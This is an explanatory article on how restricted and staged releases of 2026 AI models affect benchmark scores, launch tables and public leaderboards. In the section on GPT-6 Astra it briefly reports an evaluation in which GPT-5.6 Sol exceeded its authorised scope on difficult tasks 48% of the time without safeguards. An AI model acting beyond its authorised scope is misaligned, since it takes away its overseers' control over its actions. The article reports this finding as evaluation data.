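# How Restricted and Staged AI Model Releases Affect Evaluation and Comparison Between Labs

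## What restricted and staged releases are

An AI developer releases a model by letting people outside the company use it. The widest form is general availability, in which ordinary customers can use the model through a public product or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model). A restricted release is limited to invited, vetted or approved users. A staged release widens access in steps, for example from partners to app users and then to API customers. The two often overlap, since a staged release can start with a restricted step.

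During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind the Claude and GPT models, released several of their strongest models in these ways. They published benchmark scores with the announcements, and readers compared them with the scores of models that anyone could buy. Whether these comparisons hold depends on who tested which version of which model, on what terms, and who could use that version at the time, none of which a headline score shows.

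### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. That percentage depends on the test conditions as well as the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, with and without tools such as web search or the ability to run code. GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% without tools and 52.2% with them, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% and 51.4%. Gemini was therefore three points ahead without tools and slightly behind with them.

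A score therefore belongs to a whole setup, which includes the tools and the checkpoint, a saved state of the model during or after training. Two checkpoints can share a name and score differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document reporting the company's tests of the model, covers at least three different systems under that name. It states that its results come from the final snapshot (Anthropic's term for a checkpoint) with safeguards on, unless it notes otherwise. Some of the risk evaluations used a "helpful only" version without safeguards, and part of the alignment assessment describes earlier snapshots.

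The harness is the software that feeds tasks to a model, gives it tools and records its answers. It can greatly affect test results, as it did when outside testers examined Claude Fable 5, a public Anthropic model with filters on some subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, testers who used Anthropic's own Claude Code harness got answers to filtered questions from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, with the switch recorded only in a separate log. Testers who used the API got a refusal unless they had turned on this automatic handover to a weaker model, called a fallback, themselves.

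The effort setting controls how much computation a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Fable 5 had five levels, which *Behold Mythos!* lists as low, medium, high, xhigh and max. OpenAI ran its GPT-5.5 evaluations at xhigh in a research environment, and warned that the output could differ slightly from that of the ChatGPT available to users. GPT-5.5 at a lower setting is effectively a different system from the one in the table.

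Safeguards are the last part of the setup, and their effect on results can be small or very large. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The gap is small here, but it can be far larger in biology and cybersecurity, where the safeguards intervene most.

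### The forms a release can take

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It invited only members of a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) to use the preview. The programme aimed to find and repair flaws in critical software before attackers obtained models of similar ability. The launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Google trains competing models, but the terms restricted every partner to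 cybersecurity work, so membership did not permit general testing of the model.

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Internal-only use is a separate form of restricted release, even though nobody outside the lab receives the model. Outsiders may hear of such a model through its results. For example, OpenAI credits an internal version of GPT-5.5, running in a custom harness, with helping to find a new proof in combinatorics.

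OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in three steps. Nearly 200 early-access partners tried the model first. Paying subscribers began to get it in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, on April 23, 2026, and the API followed on April 24. OpenAI said the API came later because API deployments need different safeguards.

Two months later, on June 26, OpenAI released its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners through the API and Codex. It limited the release at the US government's request and promised general availability "in the coming weeks". The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) put the number of partners at roughly 20. Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were participating, while Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported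 in Fortune that the government had to clear customers first.

On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it described as the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released publicly with filters that block or divert some requests. Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, went to Glasswing members. Anthropic later suspended access to both models, including the public Fable 5, and then restored it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic repeated the split in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did so again on November 9 with the 5.2 pair, for which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply through verification programmes described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

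Finally, a developer can publish a model's scores first and its weights later. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run it without going through the developer.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI reported state-of-the-art results on many language benchmarks but declined to release the trained model because of concerns about malicious use, and published a much smaller one instead. According to MIT Technology Review, that first model was 8% of the full size, and OpenAI adopted the phrase "staged release" only in May, when it revised its position and began publishing successively larger versions. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters,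 came out nine months after the announcement. Other groups had released larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete staged release to study.

In 2019, OpenAI gave everyone a smaller model and then a bigger one, so outsiders could test each stage thoroughly and still know fairly little about the model that produced the headline scores. Staged releases in 2026 mostly give the same model to more people over time.

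A few papers drew on this experience. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended independent audits during the staged period and suggested that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly out of concern that auditors might expect to lose access if they shared unflattering results. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named an alternative to handing software over, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and users interact with it remotely. The developer can then limit what users do and stop them from modifying the system to get around the limits.

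Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ordered release options into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases make outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. Solaiman treated gating, the selection of who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can apply to hosted, API or downloadable models. That distinction is still useful for comparing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are both hosted and not downloadable but differ in who gets access and which filters apply. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, objected that all these schemes describe the developer's own choices, and proposed access tiers for regulators to administer.

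### Why developers hold models back

Since 2019, the reason developers have given most consistently for limiting releases is misuse. Anthropic raised a more specific version of this concern with Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws. The company expected rival models to reach the same level before long and wanted to give defenders time to patch the flaws first. Anthropic said it chose to restrict the model even though its formal safety policy did not require it, and the system card attributes the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills.

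Limited computing capacity can also restrict releases, and it probably deserves more attention than it gets. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 and planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would need usage credits until capacity allowed broader access. OpenAI likewise planned to limit a high-speed version of Sol to select customers while it expanded capacity. However, it held back Sol as a whole because the government asked it to. OpenAI complied but objected, writing that such a process should not become the long-term default.

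Critics suspect that commercial motives also play a part. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, observed that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", though he thought the caution was justified in this case. Anthropic had described a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Willison found the patch, dated March 25, and traced the surrounding code back about 27 years. This is decent evidence that the danger was real, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic also wanted the publicity.

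Fable 5's filters also screen for distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic says the aim is to stop dangerous abilities from spreading without safeguards. Blocking distillation would also protect Anthropic's sales, and outsiders have no good way to judge how much each reason matters.

### What a fair comparison needs

A difference between two models' scores can be attributed to the models only if both were tested on the same tasks with comparable settings, their versions are known, and a tester can repeat the runs.

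Comparing two models' scores requires testing both on the same tasks, but some published tables compare scores from different tasks. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, and a footnote says that each lab's scores are based on different tasks. The 15-point gap is therefore close to useless for ranking the two models.

A known version means a known name, checkpoint and state of the safeguards. Comparable settings cover effort, tools, harness and time limits. Effort levels can only be roughly matched, because "high" at one company may not use the same amount of computation as "high" at another. Tests need to be repeated because a model's results vary from one run to the next (OpenAI ran one of its Sol tests with five random seeds for that reason). People outside the company also need to be able to run them, because a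 developer has an interest in its own model's results and readers would otherwise have to rely on its word.

Invited previews mainly make it harder for outsiders to repeat a lab's tests. In April 2026, an outsider could rerun Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview only if Anthropic supplied the model. Anthropic supplied it to some external groups, including government organisations, to test for particular risks. Glasswing partners were not much better placed, because their terms limited them to cybersecurity work. A bank that ran the model through a mathematics benchmark, for example, would have gone outside those terms.

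A release to government-approved partners has the same weakness, and Sol's preview shows that test settings can also differ from those available to the public. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a timed test of exploiting software flaws, on an "alpha" API that was faster than its public one. When the company converted the timings to public speed, some runs exceeded the time limit, so a customer repeating the test at ordinary speed could have run out of time on those tasks. The previewed version was also provisional, because OpenAI meant to use the preview to adjust safeguards that were blocking legitimate work.

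Releasing a model in an app before the API makes it harder for evaluators to control settings and repeat tests. A test harness needs an API to send hundreds of tasks automatically. Someone with only the app has to enter questions by hand, and the app may behave differently from the research environment that produced the published scores. The gap between GPT-5.5's app and API releases lasted a day and did little harm, but a gap of some weeks would do more.

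When a lab releases a safeguarded version alongside one for vetted users, it can be unclear which version a score describes. The table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page includes cybersecurity and protein-design results from Mythos 5.2, which are labelled as such but printed in the Fable column, and ordinary Fable customers cannot obtain them. Models may also not be compared on the same tasks, because a question diverted to another model doesn't test the intended one. The public version can change too, so a score from launch week may not describe what a customer gets months later. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters after launch, and it changed the fallback between generations. Flagged requests to Fable 5 all went to Opus 4.8, while most flagged biology questions to Fable 5.2 go to Opus 5.

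Models that stay inside the lab fail on all four counts unless the developer discloses the details, and even then nobody outside can repeat the tests. When a developer publishes scores before releasing downloadable weights, readers are in much the same position until the release, and they may also doubt whether the released weights are the checkpoint that earned the scores. Once the weights are available, a downloaded copy does not change, and anyone with enough hardware can rerun the tests without asking permission.

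## How launch tables support a claim to lead

Developers usually announce a model with a launch table, a grid of benchmark scores that sets the new model beside its rivals. The claim to lead comes from reading along the rows. A lead is the model's score minus the best score among the rivals admitted to the comparison. If s(m) is the score of model m and R is the set of rivals, then:

lead(m, R) = s(m) − max s(r), over all r in R

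Most of the problems come from which rivals are included in R. Adding a rival can lower the new model's lead or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it, so leaving out a strong competitor, for whatever reason, can only help the new model. And if the comparison is unfair, the result of the subtraction is no guide to which model is better.

A developer can get competitors' scores for its launch table by copying the figures they published, taking them from a benchmark's public leaderboard, or running the competitors' models itself. A figure copied from a competitor usually reflects that competitor's best effort, but often in a different harness. Running every model in one harness removes that difference, but the developer then decides how hard to try to get a good score from a competitor's model. It also requires access to that model, which a restricted release can prevent.

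### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The system card for Mythos Preview compares it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview itself, normally at max effort, and averaged most results over five trials. It took the figures for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from their developers' system cards or benchmark leaderboards.

Ten of the 14 rows in Anthropic's summary include a score for another company's model. The table below gives those ten rows, in percent, and adds two columns showing the leads of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 over the better outside model.

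| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mythos Preview's lead | Opus 4.6's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 93.9 | 80.8 | — | 80.6 | +13.3 | +0.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 54.2 | +20.1 | −4.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 82.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 | +6.9 | −9.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 94.5 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 94.3 | +0.2 | −3.0 |
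| MMMLU (knowledge in 14 languages) | 92.7 | 91.1 | — | 92.6–93.6 | −0.9 to +0.1 | −2.5 to −1.5 |
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad proofs) | 97.6 | 42.3 | 95.2 | 74.4 | +2.4 | −52.9 |
| GraphWalks (very long inputs) | 80.0 | 38.7 | 21.4 | — | +58.6 | +17.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 | +12.4 | −4.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 51.4 | +12.6 | +1.0 |
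| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 79.6 | 72.7 | 75.0 | — | +4.6 | −2.3 |

Mythos Preview leads in nine of the ten rows, and the tenth, MMMLU, is too close to call. But ordinary customers could not use Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic's next-best model was Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.6 as its entry, Anthropic leads in three rows, two of them by a point or less. So whether Anthropic was well ahead or mostly behind depends on whether a restricted model counts.

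Outside tallies can make this even less clear. In *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons*, R&D World put the median lead at 13.1 points and warned that nobody had independently verified the figures. That median equals Mythos Preview's margin over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so R&D World appears to have counted Anthropic's own older model as a competitor. The choice makes little difference here, since Mythos Preview's median lead over other companies' models is 12.4 points across the nine rows where it leads.

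The source of a rival's score can matter much more. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 75.1% for GPT-5.4 is OpenAI's figure from a specialised harness, and Anthropic notes that this makes the row inexact. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% when Anthropic ran it in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness. Mythos Preview leads by 6.9 points with OpenAI's figure and 13.7 with Anthropic's.

Anthropic then repeated the test with fixes from the benchmark's next version and a four-hour time limit, because the original limits penalised slow models. Mythos Preview rose to 92.1% and GPT-5.4 to 75.3%, a lead of 16.8 points. To its credit, Anthropic put the smallest of these three leads in its main table. It left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the repeat because it could no longer reproduce that model's earlier results, including Anthropic's own from February.

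The olympiad lead of 2.4 percentage points is only one mark out of 42, since the USAMO has six problems worth seven marks each. Anthropic followed the grading method of MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each proof, three models judged it, and the lowest mark counted. Two of the judges were Anthropic's own models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic acknowledged that this could bias the result, but added that Gemini found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

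Anthropic also graded Opus 4.6 in this setup and got 42.3%, while MathArena had published 47.0%. The two groups followed the same method, but their scores differed by 4.7 points, about twice Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4. Anthropic's grading was harsher on Opus, so it may have lowered Mythos Preview's score too. Still, a one-mark lead is too small to rank the two models. Mythos Preview's 55-point lead over Opus 4.6 is far too large for grading differences to explain, and the competition took place after Mythos Preview's training data cutoff.

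Two other rows need careful reading. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each question is worth half a percentage point and the 0.2-point lead is less than one question. GraphWalks has by far the largest lead, but half of its problems exceed the one-million-token limit of Anthropic's public API (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so outsiders could not have repeated that test even if Anthropic had made the model generally available.

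Anthropic also checked for contamination, which occurs when test answers end up in the training data. For the SWE-bench tests, a Claude-based auditor compared each software fix with the reference solution and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the answer. Anthropic then removed the suspicious problems, which made up 8–15% of each benchmark at its reference threshold, and recalculated the scores. Mythos Preview's margin over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic reported filtered scores only for Claude models, so the leads over GPT-5.4 and Gemini are based on unfiltered scores. Those leads are 13 and 20 points, so they would probably survive a correction of similar size.

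Other tests were harder to clean up. CharXiv consists of questions about charts from scientific papers, and Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs in its training text. It rewrote 100 items so that the correct answers changed. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, which suggests memorisation had helped little. Anthropic also found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, which uses material such as textbooks and university exams, in its training data. It had no good way to build a clean version, so it left the result out. Only the developer can search its own training data, so an outside tester with full access to the model would still have missed some of this overlap.

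### GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026

OpenAI published fewer comparisons for the Sol preview. It chose evaluations that highlighted improvements in coding, biology and cybersecurity, and promised an expanded set once the model was broadly available. A developer that publishes a partial set chooses which evaluations to show as well as which rival models to include, so readers could learn little about Sol's weaknesses.

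The comparisons also varied in kind. OpenAI claimed a new state of the art for Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which compares it with every other model. On GeneBench, a genomics test, OpenAI claimed only that Sol beat the company's own GPT-5.5 with fewer tokens. It also introduced a "max" effort setting for Sol and an "ultra" mode in which several agents share the work. An ultra mode score would not be directly comparable with a single agent's score because it would measure the agents' combined work.

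OpenAI said Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while using only about a third of the output tokens. "Competitive" doesn't mean ahead, and OpenAI's wording gives no margin in either direction. The efficiency claim is stronger, and someone must have run Mythos Preview and counted its tokens to support it.

OpenAI does not say who tested Mythos Preview, though it states in a footnote that all models ran in ExploitBench's API harness with five random seeds. OpenAI was not among the named launch partners of Project Glasswing. The figures may have come from the benchmark's makers or from Anthropic, but OpenAI's announcement credits neither. Their unknown origin weakens the claim more than the missing margin does.

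The effort setting also matters, because a model at high effort often spends many extra tokens on a small gain. Mythos Preview at a lower setting might have come close to the same score with far fewer tokens. Anthropic had made a similar claim in April about BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. It reported that Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with 226,000 tokens per task, against 83.7% for Opus 4.6 with 1.11 million. Anthropic owned both models and could run them as it liked, but a customer without access to Mythos Preview could not check OpenAI's ratio.

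The comparison soon went out of date. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, after which the test could no longer separate the strongest models. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" when only a limited set of organisations were getting access, with wider access due within days.

One of the comparisons used to support the word "aligned" is hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI does not say whether Astra had its safeguards on in that comparison, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

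### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026

Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos meant that two versions of one model could have different leads over a competitor. R&D World (2026) collected an early example in June from Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex CLI. Mythos 5 led GPT-5.5 by 4.6 points, while Fable 5 led it by only 0.9. The gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came from fallback. Ordinary customers could not use Mythos 5, so about four-fifths of its lead was unavailable to them.

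The double naming also caused mistakes. Two days after that launch, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of its system card. It also corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test, from max to high.

Anthropic's November table for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mostly reports Fable's scores, measured with safeguards on and at the highest available effort unless Anthropic notes otherwise. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) counted 15 score lines and found that one of the two new models leads in 13. Three of the 15 lines include no score from another company, and in a fourth the labs used different tasks. Fable leads in ten of the remaining eleven. The claim to lead therefore holds up well, although three of those ten lines compare Fable with only one outside model, GPT-6 Astra, because they have no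 score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Two rows show how a lead changes with the choice of rivals. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, Fable 5.2 74.6%, GPT-6 Astra 68.1%, Carbon 64.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 58.7%. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Carbon scored 53.9%, Fable 51.4%, Opus 5.5 42.5% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%. The table gives Fable's lead in percentage points as each rival is added to the comparison.

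| Rivals admitted | Terminal-Bench-Science | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +6.5 | +10.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 | +6.5 | +8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon | +6.5 | −2.5 |
| All of these and Mythos 5.2 | −0.7 | no separate Mythos score |

On the science test, Mythos 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 7.2 points, slightly more than Fable's 6.5. Criticizing Anthropic over the last row would be odd, because Mythos is the same model as Fable with different safeguards. But customers without vetted access still get Fable, which has the smaller lead.

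Whether Carbon belongs in a comparison of publicly available models depends on the date. Google announced it on October 28 and at first gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it was beating Opus 5.5 on a prominent index by October 29. Carbon was still in limited release when Anthropic published its table on November 9, and *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) reported its wider release on November 10. If only publicly available models count, Fable led AutomationBench by 8.9 points on November 9 and trailed by 2.5 on November 10, with no new test in between. Anthropic included Carbon in its table anyway, so the table showed Fable trailing on that benchmark.

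Effort settings also vary within the table. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software fix is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable scored 49.1% at xhigh effort and Carbon scored 41.1% at medium. Some of that eight-point gap may come from effort. Fable leads the strongest outside rival, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 42.8%, by 6.3 points. Carbon would need 1.8 more points at a higher setting to overtake Astra and narrow that lead. But more effort doesn't always help. Franzen found in Anthropic's system card that Fable did worse on this test at max than at xhigh, at an average cost of $44.70 a task.

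Fable's biggest lead in percentage points is 35.1 over GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test. Anthropic ran the test internally, so OpenAI had no part in choosing the setup for its model. The result may still be right, and the gap is too large for small differences in setup to explain.

In the cybersecurity and protein-design rows, where Mythos 5.2 replaces Fable, the Opus 5.5 scores come from runs without safeguards. On CyScenarioBench, OpenAI's entry is GPT-6 Cyber instead of the GPT-6 Astra used in the rest of the column, so the row contains no ordinary public model. Each lab's score also comes from different tasks, so Mythos 5.2 has no measured lead on this benchmark. Comparing its 76.3% with the 61.7% of Mythos 5.1 is more useful because both scores come from Anthropic's tasks, and it suggests a gain of 14.6 points in one generation. The other two rows in this group contain only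 Claude models.

Eight days after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. OpenAI claimed a nine-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2系列* (2026). If OpenAI started from the 68.1% that Anthropic had listed for GPT-6 Astra, the new model scores about 77.1%, and Fable, which led GPT-6 Astra by 6.5 points, trails the new model by 2.5. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, also put OpenAI first on this test in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

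OpenAI's comparison featured Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost, and noted that Fable's leaderboard score left out nine tasks that a fallback model had completed. By the same figures, Fable was 0.3 points behind the older GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's table does not include this test, though Fable may not have had a leaderboard result on launch day.

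### Beam's scores before its weights

A lab can also publish a launch table before it releases a model's weights. Reflection AI previewed Beam, its first open model, on October 5, 2026, with scores and a chart that compared them with the number of tokens each model used. According to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), the weights followed on October 16. Readers had no means of checking the claim during the eleven days in between.

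Reflection's chart included models from Z.ai, Alibaba, Thinking Machines Lab, Nvidia and Meta but none from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with a reputation for efficiency. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that Beam compared favourably with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but readers cannot judge that from the chart.

The chart was also out of date by the time Beam's weights were released. It included Meta's Muse Glimmer, but Meta had released the larger Muse Spark Open on October 15. Marshall noted that, by the companies' own scores, neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Reflection's case for Beam was that it finished tasks with fewer tokens, so leaving DeepSeek out of the efficiency chart weakens that case.

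Beam's early scores were still a smaller problem than Mythos Preview's, because from October 16 outsiders could test the 501-billion-parameter model and add DeepSeek to the comparison themselves. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* that Reflection also released its post-training recipes, which let outsiders study how it had trained the model after the initial stage.

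### The case for self-reported tables

Readers cannot always ignore a developer's table and wait for independent tests, because for some restricted models it is unclear when such tests will be possible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that outside evaluators could test Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not released publicly. Anthropic similarly observed that, because Mythos Preview had no public release, its system card accounted for much more of the available information than usual. A reader who rejected Anthropic's figures would have had little other evidence apart from some independent cybersecurity tests.

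Developers are also more candid in these tables than critics sometimes allow, and they include details that a developer trying to mislead readers would have left out. Anthropic disclosed the two in-house olympiad judges, the mismatched harnesses and the different cybersecurity tasks. It also included AutomationBench, where Carbon won, and one scoring of a knowledge-work test on which the cheaper Opus 5.5 beat Fable by 1800 to 1785. OpenAI disclosed that Fable's score was missing nine tasks, even though it used that score to claim a win.

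Independent results have supported a lab's broad claim to lead in at least one case. After GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis still ranked Fable 5.2 first on its overall index, with Astra second. So Anthropic's table gave a fair picture of overall strength, although Fable's lead on Terminal-Bench-Science lasted only about a week.

A developer can be candid about the results in its launch table and still leave out others. Anthropic told readers that it had dropped MMMU-Pro, but readers can't count the tests that a developer ran and left out without saying so. These omissions matter most when a lead is small, because a company that runs many tests will come out slightly ahead on some of them by luck.

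## How public leaderboards treat models the public cannot use

Developers choose which rival models appear in their own launch tables. On a public leaderboard, the operator chooses, and must decide how to handle models that most people can't use. Listing only publicly available models may leave out the strongest one, while listing the best model the operator has measured may put one at the top that no reader can buy. For part of June 2026, which model led depended on which of these conventions the operator followed.

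### Arena's rules for listing a model

Arena follows the first convention. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The project started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, described billions of dollars of investment as depending on its scores.

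Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores. On the usual scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means about 51%.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on April 30, limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. An undated version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, narrows this to the "global public". It is probably newer, because it covers an agent mode that Arena launched in June. A model on sale in only one country could have qualified under the April wording but not under the other. In both versions, a model needs to meet one of four conditions:

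- Anyone can download its weights.
- Anyone can reach it through a public API with transparent pricing and documentation.
- Anyone can use it through a public service such as ChatGPT or the Gemini app.
- The developer releases it early in Arena's own Direct Chat, and publicly commits to a wider release no later than two weeks after Arena publishes the score.

To use the early route, the developer must also confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it intends to release, and must give Arena access for at least 30 days. Arena marks the score as preliminary until the official release. If the developer misses the deadline, withdraws access too soon or releases a different model, Arena removes the entry until it can evaluate the model again. The APIs of models that are already public must similarly stay accessible for 30 days after launch.

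Developers can also test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, sends the results privately to the developer and takes the model down. The developer can withdraw the model before then, and receives conversation data from the test to help improve it. If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer can therefore learn how a restricted model compares with its public rivals while customers see no score.

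The table below applies these rules to some of the year's releases. The listing dates come from Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which had no entry for any Mythos model as of October 26.

| Release | Who could use it at first | How it qualifies | First Arena listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7 | Project Glasswing members | It doesn't | None |
| Muse Spark, April 8 | Users of Meta's meta.ai | Public service | April 9 |
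| GPT-5.5, April 23 | Paying ChatGPT and Codex users | Public service, then API | April 27 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9 | Ordinary customers | Public API and apps | June 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 9 | Project Glasswing members | It doesn't | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26 | About 20 partners | Only after wider release | July 10 |
| Beam, October 5 | Scores only | Open weights from October 16 | October 16 |

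The two-week limit hardly helps restricted releases. Google widened access to Gemini 4 Carbon 13 days after announcing it, so it would have met the deadline. But to use the early route, Google would have had to put Carbon in Direct Chat, where anyone could talk to it, when it was giving the model only to selected cybersecurity defenders. OpenAI would have had the same problem with Sol. The route suits a company like Reflection AI, which published Beam's weights 11 days after its scores and could have let Arena's visitors try the model in between.

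### Public models that testers cannot reach

GPT-5.5 met Arena's definition of a public model when it reached ChatGPT, a day before testers could use the API. The delay mattered even for Willison's informal benchmark, which asks a model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. In *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API* (2026), Willison says he prefers to test through an API because ChatGPT and other products may add hidden instructions that affect the result.

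Willison got around the delay by having Claude Code study the published code of OpenAI's Codex tool, then building a plugin that sent prompts through his Codex subscription. The plugin let him change the effort setting. GPT-5.5 used 39 reasoning tokens on the drawing at the default setting and 9,322 at xhigh. Someone typing the same request into an app might not know which setting had produced the picture.

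Muse Spark illustrates the problem better than GPT-5.5, which is a mild case. *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* (Willison, 2026) reported that anyone with a Facebook or Instagram login could try the model on April 8, but Meta offered the API only as a private preview to select users. Artificial Analysis (2026) still published scores for it, including 1427 on GDPval-AA, a test of real-world work tasks on which GPT-5.4 scored 1676. Users with only chat access could not easily rerun such a test.

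Arena's definition is reasonable for a leaderboard that ranks models people can use, but a listing isn't evidence that independent testers can repeat a lab's benchmark scores.

### Llama 4 Maverick and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

An episode from April 2025 helps explain Arena's rules on identical models. Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick with downloadable weights, but the leaderboard listed a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, said it was adding the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and promised to update its policies.

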